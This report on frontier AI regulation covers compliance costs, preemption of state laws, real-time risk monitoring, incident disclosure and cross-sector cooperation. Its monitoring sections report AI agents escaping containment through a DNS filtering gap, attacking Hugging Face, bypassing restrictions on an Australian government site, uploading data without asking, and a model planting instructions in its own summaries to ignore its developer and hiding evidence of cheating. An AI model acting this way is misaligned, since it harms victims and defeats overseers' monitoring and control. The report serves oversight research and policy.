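These figures support the critics on one point. The largest model costs about 33 times as much as the smallest, but compliance costs less than twice as much, so compliance is 19 times as large a share of the smallest model's cost. That share is still only a little over 1 per cent.

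The Future Society, which favours stricter rules, calls its cost figures rough. The figures also leave out sales lost to delay, which could be the largest cost. In the earlier illustration, a developer with $10 billion in revenue lost $2.7 million for each day it held back a new model, which is more than the total compliance cost for the largest model in the table.

American cost estimates are also small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examines a Biden-era proposal that developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups called this far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency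 payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. The top of that range is 0.16 per cent of revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million threshold.

Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the first year's work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Rinehart treats these answers as a rough check on the official figure, and they are not reliable enough for much more. Government estimates of paperwork are also unreliable. A 2018 GAO review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

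All these figures are forecasts, and none measures what a developer has spent to comply with SB 53 or the EU's rules for AI models.

Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), neither California's law nor New York's is meant to apply to small developers, and New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities. A training run that reaches the 10^26 threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, according to estimates in *SB 53 FAQs*, and few early-stage startups can afford that. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against broad rules on AI use than against the frontier laws.

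### Will the largest companies write the rules?

Companies may benefit from a law that costs them money if it costs their rivals more. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, and that those companies then often write the rules. Economists call this regulatory capture. UC Davis cites a report that SB 53 followed months of intense discussions with the industry, including Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

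Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a version of this argument in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also asking for relief from competition law, an arrangement he calls a cartel.

The essay's most useful precedent is the market for bond ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three rating firms but never published criteria for other firms to qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised firms, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. A law that let only a few approved firms audit AI developers could repeat this mistake. Illinois's conflict-of-interest rules reduce the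 risk, but the developer still pays its auditor.

Gomez's objection also applies to voluntary schemes. Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports his view that a small group of companies should not be in charge of making AI safe. Two weeks later, six large companies signed the Joint Commitment. A legislature at least has to vote in public, and smaller companies can lobby it.

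Developers of open-weight models also complain that safety arguments are helping a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier, a warning Konwinski (2026) makes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Many of the industry's biggest companies share at least some of this concern. They signed a letter in July from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in support of open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*), but Anthropic did not.

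Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a duty to withdraw a dangerous model or monitor its users could amount to a ban on open release. Legislators can exempt weaker open models, as the EU does for some of its duties. The conflict remains for the most capable models, because researchers value being able to download the weights, which is also what makes a mistaken release permanent.

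The lobbying record complicates the claim that large companies want regulation because it keeps small rivals out. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both called Trump in May 2026 to raise concerns about the planned executive order on AI, and that the president cancelled the signing. Platformer describes Meta as lobbying aggressively against state rules. Such lobbying weakens the rules for everyone, so it does not support the claim. It is still a reason to distrust rules that the industry helped to write, and a stronger reason to distrust rules that it wrote alone.

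### Could a month's delay cost a country its lead?

In an August 2026 essay, summarised in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that any policy that slowed American AI releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. If a foreign rival is only four weeks behind, a month's delay could erase the lead. Koonin has a similar worry about military and economic power, and describes regulation that slows only Western developers as "strategic abdication".

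Delaying a release does not necessarily delay research. While officials test a finished model, its developer can use it internally and start work on the next one. A fixed 30-day review would make each release a month late, but the delays would not accumulate. The effect would be larger if the company needed sales or user feedback from one model to fund or guide the next.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both still among the leading developers after the interruptions of June 2026. This is limited evidence, because each interruption lasted less than a month and involved only one company's models. A longer or repeated delay could do more damage.

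The objection also applies to only some laws. The state frontier laws cause a delay only if a developer's own framework calls for more testing. *Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026) presents Zuckerberg's proposal as an alternative to the voluntary federal review. Waiting does a company the same harm whether it waits by choice or under a legal order, so the objection that a month is too long applies to the voluntary review as well.

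Meta would instead give the government access to models during training, so that officials could test them before they were finished. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) note in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* that Meta would also lend the government technical staff. This could save time, but a partly trained model may not yet have the dangerous abilities that officials are looking for, so some testing would still have to wait for the finished version.

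### Can a national law do any good if other countries ignore it?

Koonin's main argument is that no country can control AI development elsewhere. It rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which need large facilities and rare materials. Inspectors can visit the facilities, count the materials and look for signs of a test. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can at least screen for dangerous sequences.

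AI leaves much less to inspect. Koonin writes that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers would look like weather forecasting from the outside. Anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds, and much of the underlying research is public.

Governments also have strong reasons to cheat on an agreement. Koonin points to climate treaties, where countries withdrew or quietly revised their targets when compliance became expensive. He expects worse with AI because of its military value. Secretive governments could ignore the rules while open societies followed them publicly. Restraint would also be unpopular at home because it could slow progress in medicine and many other fields.

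The argument about detection is weaker for frontier models than for small ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites public reports of a planned $100 billion computing cluster that would use three to eight gigawatts of electricity, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. A government could hardly hide such a site, but it could hide what the computers were doing, so an agreement would still need inspectors with access to the site or some technical way to check. As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability may take less computing power, which would make Koonin's example more relevant.

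Koonin also warns that a developer could move abroad to avoid domestic supervision. But the EU Act and New York's law would still apply to any models it offered in those places, so it would have to give up its customers there to escape the rules. It could publish a model's weights and let others distribute them, but it would lose much of its income from the model.

This objection applies to any national rule, however well drafted. But it counts against laws intended to control AI everywhere, and SB 53 is not one of them. Koonin accepts domestic transparency duties because they make companies within a country's reach more accountable, and he supports narrow international agreements on subjects such as AI-designed biological weapons. The Joint Commitment does even less about foreign developers, since all six signatories are American.

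### Should Congress override the states?

A developer that sells across the United States may have to follow the laws of many states. UC Davis counted 1,116 state bills on AI between 2020 and 2025, of which 175 became law, and at least 40 states passed one or more. The Trump administration argues that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on startups.

The number of bills exaggerates the burden on frontier developers. Many dealt with funding or set up government bodies. The three frontier laws are very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement, and a developer that meets New York's reporting deadline will normally meet California's as well. CSIS found that the main state bills shared core priorities with approaches abroad.

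Federal officials have tried several ways to preempt, or override, state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans in Congress were promoting new preemption language in November 2025. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes most of what followed, and *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers the bipartisan draft from June.

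| Date | Federal move | Intended effect on state laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force sues over state AI laws; states with "onerous" ones lose access to some federal broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Congress would set a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | State laws on AI development would give way for three years |
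| 1 July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Laws like Colorado's AI Act would give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a narrower House bill | States could not add duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
| 19 November 2026 | Revised outline of the FRONTIER Act | Only state laws weaker than the federal one would give way |

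None of these moves had become a federal statute by early December 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. Under the executive order, government lawyers can challenge those laws in court, but judges would decide the outcome.

Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to the change, although the legislature had amended the act before.

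The proposals in Congress would also have added federal duties. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft required an audit of the leading developers every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which lets states keep their general consumer laws and rules on children. However, the three subjects it restricts make up most of what the state frontier laws require.

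Trahan's November outline would turn the federal law into a minimum that states could exceed. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the outline's chances there, though a bill would still need the president's signature. A federal minimum would protect stricter state laws, but it would not give companies one national rule. It could also be hard to apply. If federal law gave developers five days to report a wide range of incidents, and a state gave them three days to report a much narrower range, someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

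The complaint about differing state laws concerns who makes the rules, so a good federal law would resolve it without a return to voluntary commitments. A national pledge also avoids conflicting state duties, which is an advantage over separate state laws. But cancelling state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement would reduce developers' duties rather than simplify them.

### Can a duty to report discourage companies from looking?

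Arnold and Llerena worry that a duty to report could make developers look less carefully for problems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test costs 5 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault, and finding it early saves the company 50. The test saves 10 on average, for a net gain of 5. If the company must also report the fault, and the resulting investigation and publicity cost it 40, the test saves only 2 on average, and the company loses 3 by running it.

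Binding rules can encourage superficial compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high costs give companies a reason to avoid the substance of the EU AI Act, while large fines give them a reason to obey its exact wording. Koonin similarly fears that documentation duties could become "compliance theater".

The remedy is to require the test as well as the report, as Arnold and Llerena's proposed minimum standards would. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 3 for skipping the test would again make the test worth running. Under SB 53, a developer can reduce what it must report by promising in its framework to look for less.

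Legislators can also make reporting less damaging for honest companies. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential way to report safety incidents and exempt developers' assessment reports from federal public records law, according to PolicyRisk (2026). Confidentiality reduces bad publicity, but it keeps the public from judging whether officials acted on what they learned. Annual summaries like those the states plan to publish are a reasonable compromise if they contain enough detail.

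The sources that raise this objection support it with reasoning but don't measure how AI developers changed their testing after a reporting law. Voluntary disclosure creates a similar temptation, because a company that promises to publish its test results can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests.

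## What is real-time risk monitoring, and what can it catch?

A duty to report incidents achieves little if developers do not know what their systems are doing. Real-time risk monitoring is the continuous collection and review of signals from AI systems in use, fast enough for someone to act before harm spreads. OpenAI's monitoring fell well short of that in July 2026, when the company took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay, but it can also raise false alarms and reduce privacy.

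### Why testing before release is not enough

A test before release covers one version of a model, with the tools and instructions the testers gave it. Customers then change those conditions. A business might connect a model its developer tested as a chatbot to email and payment systems, where a mistake can move money. Users may also find a jailbreak that no tester tried.

Even if nothing changed, most tests would miss rare failures. If one session in a million is dangerous, a developer that tests 100,000 sessions has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous session. It would need to test about three million to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and the test sessions would have to resemble real ones. A service with 10 million sessions a day reaches three million in about seven hours.

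Other failures do not show in the model's answer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes two occasions on which OpenAI's models uploaded material to public file-hosting services to get citations or image-search results, without asking the user. A tester who graded only the answers could have missed both uploads, while a monitor that tracked the models' tool use might have caught them.

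A developer's own use of a model also changes the risk. When OpenAI moves a model out of isolated research and lets staff use it for everyday work, the model can reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI tests the model again before the move, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Those records come from earlier models, so they may not cover what the new model does differently.

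Testing is still the only way to find a danger before the model reaches anyone, and the results help a company decide what to monitor.

### From signal to report

Monitoring has five steps, and a failure at any one can make the others useless. An escape at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 involved all five steps. An agent working on a research question in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. The times in the table come from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

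| Step | What it involves | 20 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | A record of something the system did | The agent contacts an outside chatbot |
| Threshold | A rule for which signals deserve attention | The monitoring system raises an alert within 15 minutes |
| Human review | A person decides whether the alarm is real | Someone acknowledges the alert three minutes later |
| Response | Someone, or an automatic control, stops or limits the system | The automatic shutdown fails; a person stops the run about two and a half hours later |
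| Report to others | People outside the team learn what happened | OpenAI publishes an incident report within a week |

OpenAI noticed and stopped this escape far sooner than the one in July, but the failed shutdown let the run continue for about two and a half hours after a person saw the alert. The threshold was probably easy to set, since an agent in a sealed environment has no legitimate reason to contact the internet. Most signals are more ambiguous. For example, a request to find flaws in software could come from a criminal or from the engineer who maintains it.

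**Signals** of a problem can come from automated monitoring, employees or users under OpenAI's incident plan, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Response teams then work out the cause and scope and try to contain the problem.

The most useful signal for automated monitoring is often the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat, so OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor. But an AI agent can interfere with this record. Fried and Sabin report that an unreleased model inserted instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Other models left notes telling themselves to hide the evidence after cheating.

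Checking actions one at a time can also miss violations, because an agent can break a rule through a series of steps that each look harmless. For long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is a sensible way to handle an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the user knows what they were, but it offers no protection when the user is the source of the danger.

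### How quickly can a company stop a model?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes overlapping layers of protection, so that one can limit the damage when another fails. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model safe. It monitors all use of its frontier models at this stage. If a model reaches the internet, the system is meant to call security staff and stop the job automatically.

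OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so a halt does not depend on researchers remembering to write a stop function. The delay arises because those computers briefly store their permission to keep running, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops too, which is the right default after a failed control left the model running in September.

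The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule gives the order. If the order had come as soon as a person acknowledged the September alert, the whole sequence would have taken about 19 minutes. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, OpenAI's agents created nearly a million shortened web links between 9 and 13 July for use in the attack on Hugging Face. At that average rate, they would have created about 2,600 in 19 minutes. For the clearest violations, an automatic halt is therefore safer than waiting for a person, if it works.

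Control Room covers research, not the public's use of ChatGPT. Once a model is on sale, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on filters and on later investigation. No developer can halt a copy of an open-weight model that someone else is running.

OpenAI reported all of these figures itself. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one AI company's monitoring, which is a good reason to check companies' accounts of their own monitoring independently. An auditor could test the 35-second figure by ordering a halt without warning and timing it.

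### Why do most alarms turn out to be false?

Dangerous sessions are so rare that even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones will flag 9 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a second review keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones will remain.

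| | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of the total that is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by the second review | about 8 | about 100 | 7.5% |

The monitor alone raises about 10,000 alarms, of which 9 are real. After the second review, 108 alarms remain, of which about 8 are real, or roughly one in 13.

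The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

(d × s) ÷ (d × s + (1 − d) × f)

where d is the share of sessions that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous sessions the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions it flags. When d is tiny, f matters most. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would add one true alarm a day. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would remove about 9,000 false ones.

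The second review also makes the human work manageable. If people spent five minutes on each of the 10,009 first-stage alarms, the company would need about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. If an automated second review reduced these to 108, seven people could spend half an hour on each. They would also be more likely to take an alarm seriously, because a reviewer who sees more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing them by habit.

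The drawback is that the two stages together miss about two dangerous sessions a day, or nearly 700 a year. They could miss more if both stages rely on the same clues, because a user who disguises a request well enough to get past the first might also get past the second. The calculation assumes that the second review works equally well for every kind of danger.

How strict the monitor should be depends on what happens after an alarm. If the company closes every session the monitor flags, it interrupts about 1,100 harmless users for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous session is at least 1,100 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one. If the company waits for the second review, the figure falls to about 12. Interrupting 1,100 harmless users may be acceptable to stop one person from getting help with a biological weapon, but clearly not to stop a rude message,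 so one threshold won't suit both.

A company cannot learn its catch rate from its alarms, because the sessions its monitor misses do not set any off. It has to plant test cases and count how many the monitor finds. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its true catch rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 per cent. Real attackers may also behave differently from the testers who wrote the cases.

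### Developers, businesses and public bodies see different harms

Developers can see what their models do across many customers. OpenAI investigates misuse after the fact by connecting information from several accounts, which can expose an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its duties under California and EU law, covers models it has released, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight.

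The business that deploys a model has to monitor its effects, because the developer usually cannot see what happens after the model gives its answer. If an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, the developer may see the CVs and the ranking, but the employer knows whom it hired and can check whether the model keeps rejecting qualified people over 50.

Even a careful business sees only its own cases. Ten hospitals might each notice one strange error in the same diagnostic tool and treat it as bad luck. A public body that received all ten reports could recognise that the tool was faulty.

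The EU AI Act connects the first two of these. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the businesses that use it. Those businesses must also monitor the system. If a serious incident occurs, the provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of it to tell the authorities.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, lists the monitoring and incident duties as in force since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed obligations for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Probably the monitoring articles took effect on schedule but have little to apply to until those obligations begin, so regulators are unlikely to receive many reports before then.

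### What incident databases can add

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI and groups them by event. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack draws on 12 reports from the press, the companies and researchers, and includes a dated timeline and links to similar cases. Researchers can use such entries to compare failures across companies without needing anyone's permission.

An incident cannot be entered in the database until someone makes it public. The database lists the attack as occurring on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so the entry could not have appeared for at least five days. It took ten days for the responsible company to be named, and a detailed technical reconstruction did not appear until 25 September. These delays are short compared with other cases. One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had happened about 11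 months earlier, in October 2025.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that automatically collects and classifies cases in real time from news sources around the world. It can detect an incident only after the news reports it, so an incident that stays secret for three months reaches the monitor at least three months late.

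Both also depend on what journalists find interesting. A rogue agent that breaks into a well-known company will get plenty of coverage, while a benefits office that wrongly rejects claims for a year may get none. Neither source can show how common a harm is, because news reports do not include how often a system worked properly. If the number of entries doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, or more people may be using it, or reporters may be paying more attention.

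### What the US learned from monitoring drugs

Drug regulators have a similar problem because clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. A 2007 law required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system that looks for these effects after a drug is approved. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* reports that the system, Sentinel, reached full-scale operation in 2016 with data on at least 100 million people. By October 2025, it was collecting new data on 138.7 million members (Sentinel Initiative, 2025).

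Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains how the Sentinel System works. Public and private insurers put their patient records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. To study a drug, the operations centre sends every insurer the same program. Each insurer runs it and returns only summary results, which the centre combines for the FDA.

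The FDA pursued 86 studies through Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. These studies contributed to four drug label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 of them the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. After doctors published a report of dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to study how often children on beta-blockers had the problem, and then approved new warnings.

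Sentinel has also helped to remove a safety rule. Patients taking clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, had to have regular blood tests under a safety programme. The FDA used Sentinel data on how the programme was working in its review, and ended the programme in June 2025. Good monitoring can therefore help answer the objection that rules go out of date, by showing which ones are no longer worth keeping.

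Sentinel was better at checking suspicions than at raising them. The FDA began using it routinely to screen widely used new drugs for unexpected problems. By the end of 2024, this screening had produced two statistical alerts, both of which the FDA closed after a first look. Much of the other screening matched what clinical trials had already found, which was reassuring but provided no new information. The nadolol case began with an observant doctor. An AI equivalent would probably also need reports from users, staff and researchers, and could then use pooled data to check whether a reported problem was common.

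Over the same three years, the FDA also found the system inadequate for 134 safety concerns. Among those unrelated to pregnancy, the most common reason was missing clinical data, such as laboratory results. A monitoring system can only analyse what somebody records, and AI companies would likewise have to decide what to log before they knew which questions regulators would ask.

Sentinel is also slow. In October 2025, its 2024 data were probably incomplete, and its 2023 data may have been too. It is a good precedent for pooling sensitive data, but not for stopping harm within minutes.

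Another difficulty in copying Sentinel for AI is that the best records of a frontier model's conduct belong to its developer, which may have reason to hide problems. The insurers that hold Sentinel's data do not make the drugs, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. A public body that asked developers the same question, such as how often their agents used a password nobody had given them, would need some way to check the answers.

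### Privacy, trade secrets and the case for periodic reports

Monitoring software, and sometimes people, read what users tell an AI system, including questions about illness, debt or a failing marriage. In the earlier example, people reviewing every first-stage alarm would read about 3.65 million harmless sessions a year. An automated second review would cut that to about 36,500, so reducing false alarms protects privacy as well as saving work. Companies can also limit how long they keep flagged sessions, but investigators who connect activity across accounts need longer records and learn much more about each person.

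Sentinel's method would help with the next step, when information leaves the company. A regulator rarely needs the conversations themselves to learn how often a problem occurs, but it does need them to investigate a particular incident, as METR and Redwood Research did when they read OpenAI's transcripts.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Logs can contain customers' confidential code or reveal how a company trains its models, and a full description of a security flaw could help someone exploit it before the company fixes it. These reasons justify withholding details from competitors and attackers, but they do not justify hiding an incident from an authority that can keep it confidential.

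Many harms also develop too slowly to trigger an alarm. No single session shows that a recruitment tool is unfair or that people are losing skills they no longer practise. For these harms, a report every three or six months is cheaper, less intrusive and more informative than a live feed. It can include the totals that incident databases lack: how many sessions the company monitored, how many alarms were real, how many planted tests the monitor caught, and how long the company took to respond. An auditor can check a fixed report more easily than a stream of alerts.

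Periodic reports are too slow for dealing with an agent that is attacking someone now. How soon a developer reports a risk should depend on how fast the harm can spread. For example, a developer may need to notify someone about an escaped agent within hours but report on bias every few months.

### Who has to receive the signal?

An alert that stays inside a company can help it fix a problem, but nobody outside can judge whether it did. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the hacking test and let the test continue. Monitoring makes a company accountable only when the alert also reaches someone who can demand a change and who gains nothing from ignoring the problem.

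OpenAI has partly done this. Under the disclosure policy it announced in September 2026, any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff place it on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin describe. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer and have no stated deadline. Outsiders may therefore hear last about the incidents that matter most to them, although OpenAI says it may publish an early notice.

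The company also decides which track a case belongs on. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders, who also work for OpenAI. According to 日本時事新聞, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety decisions, and this adds some distance from the staff under pressure to release a model. The policy is voluntary, and Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common disclosure standard.

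The people an AI system has harmed need to be told first, because they can change passwords, close accounts or warn their own customers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. TechSpot reports that the authorities were not told until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the Australian government should have been able to check for itself three months earlier.

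Victims also need to know whom to call. Covino and colleagues propose a common format for alerts about AI agents, and lasting identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Hugging Face could have used such identifiers to learn whose agents were attacking it if the agents had kept them, but agents willing to alter their own logs might well have removed the identifiers.

A public authority needs direct access to monitoring results, staff who can interpret them and the power to act on them. The FDA receives Sentinel's results directly, employs people who can interpret them and can change a drug's label. It also has a legal reason to keep the system useful, because it must find Sentinel and the agency's own database of side-effect reports insufficient before it can order a company to run certain studies of an approved drug. California's officials receive summaries written by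 developers, and SB 53 gives them no power to query a developer's logs themselves, so they can learn that a company has a warning system but not whether the company keeps ignoring the warnings.

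## Who has to work together, and what makes collaboration across sectors hold?

An official who could read every log at one AI company would still miss most of an attack that ran through several, so finding the rest takes cooperation. "Cross-sector collaboration" can mean that governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups work together on the same models. They might agree how to test them, or a government laboratory might help a developer measure how well a model hacks. It can also mean that the AI industry works with the industries its products affect, such as banks, hospitals and electricity companies. Their knowledge is needed because, for example, only an electricity company knows which of its control systems it can switch off without causing a blackout.

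### What each party can see

| Party | What it knows | What it usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | What an account asked the model to do, and how the model answered | What happened on the target's network |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which computers, and where their traffic goes | The purpose of the traffic |
| Bank, hospital or utility | What an intruder touched, and which systems must keep running | Which model or customer was behind the intrusion |
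| Government | Intelligence about hostile groups, with powers to search and arrest | Routine access to companies' systems |
| Researchers and civil society | Independent tests, and the experience of people AI has harmed | Money, and access to models and logs |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace AI agents to the people running them and explains why the developer's records matter. The person running an agent controls its instructions, its tools and the computers it works from, but most people rent the model from a company that logs each request against an account. The method cannot trace an agent if the person running it also runs the model on private computers.

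Websites are in a weaker position. The internet company Cloudflare argues that they bear nearly all the burden of 14 problems with AI agents because they see the agent but never the person using it (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A scrambled label for each user is a partial remedy. It lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone using the same agent, but the site still needs the agent's provider to identify the user.

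### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. AI is suspected in many of these cases, but the figures do not show how many it caused.

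The trade in stolen AI access shows how one attack can cross several industries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials that let a business use AI models through the cloud. Some victims have faced fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands. If a thief uses a furniture maker's account to attack a hospital, each organization sees only part of the attack. The furniture maker gets an unexpected bill, the cloud provider sees heavy use, the model's developer sees suspicious requests from a furniture company, and the hospital sees an intruder.

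Attackers can also split work between models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attacker used both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude, so neither developer had the whole record. In Taiwan, attackers apparently used agents to explore government systems, steal data and then move on to the government's IT suppliers, according to an analysis by the security company Dream, reported by Just Security.

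Good security practice is a more urgent defence against these threats than collaboration. The British agency said that the autumn attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An early warning does little for a hospital that has not updated its software and has no staff to act on the warning. An August 2026 letter on cyber defence, signed by companies and quoted by DW, urged governments to fund essential services that lack the staff or budget to respond. The US government had meanwhile cut the staff of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, by around a third.

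### What AI developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023, is the main channel between them. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and dangerous capabilities (such as help with biological weapons). The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's warning to improve its filters but not to plan a product.

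That document, from May 2026, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum. In August the Forum's home page named only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those four founded the Forum, so the shorter list may not mean that Amazon and Meta have left.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These results are useful, but the update gives no figures and no example of a danger that sharing averted, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies share their worst problems or only the convenient ones. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still exploring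 how to share with governments.

The Forum distinguishes this voluntary exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event. It warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. That is a fair concern, but a company should not be able to avoid reporting an incident by discussing it privately with its competitors. A law can address both concerns by tying the duty to the event itself, whether or not the company has told anyone.

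### Government institutes, standards committees and sector regulators

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

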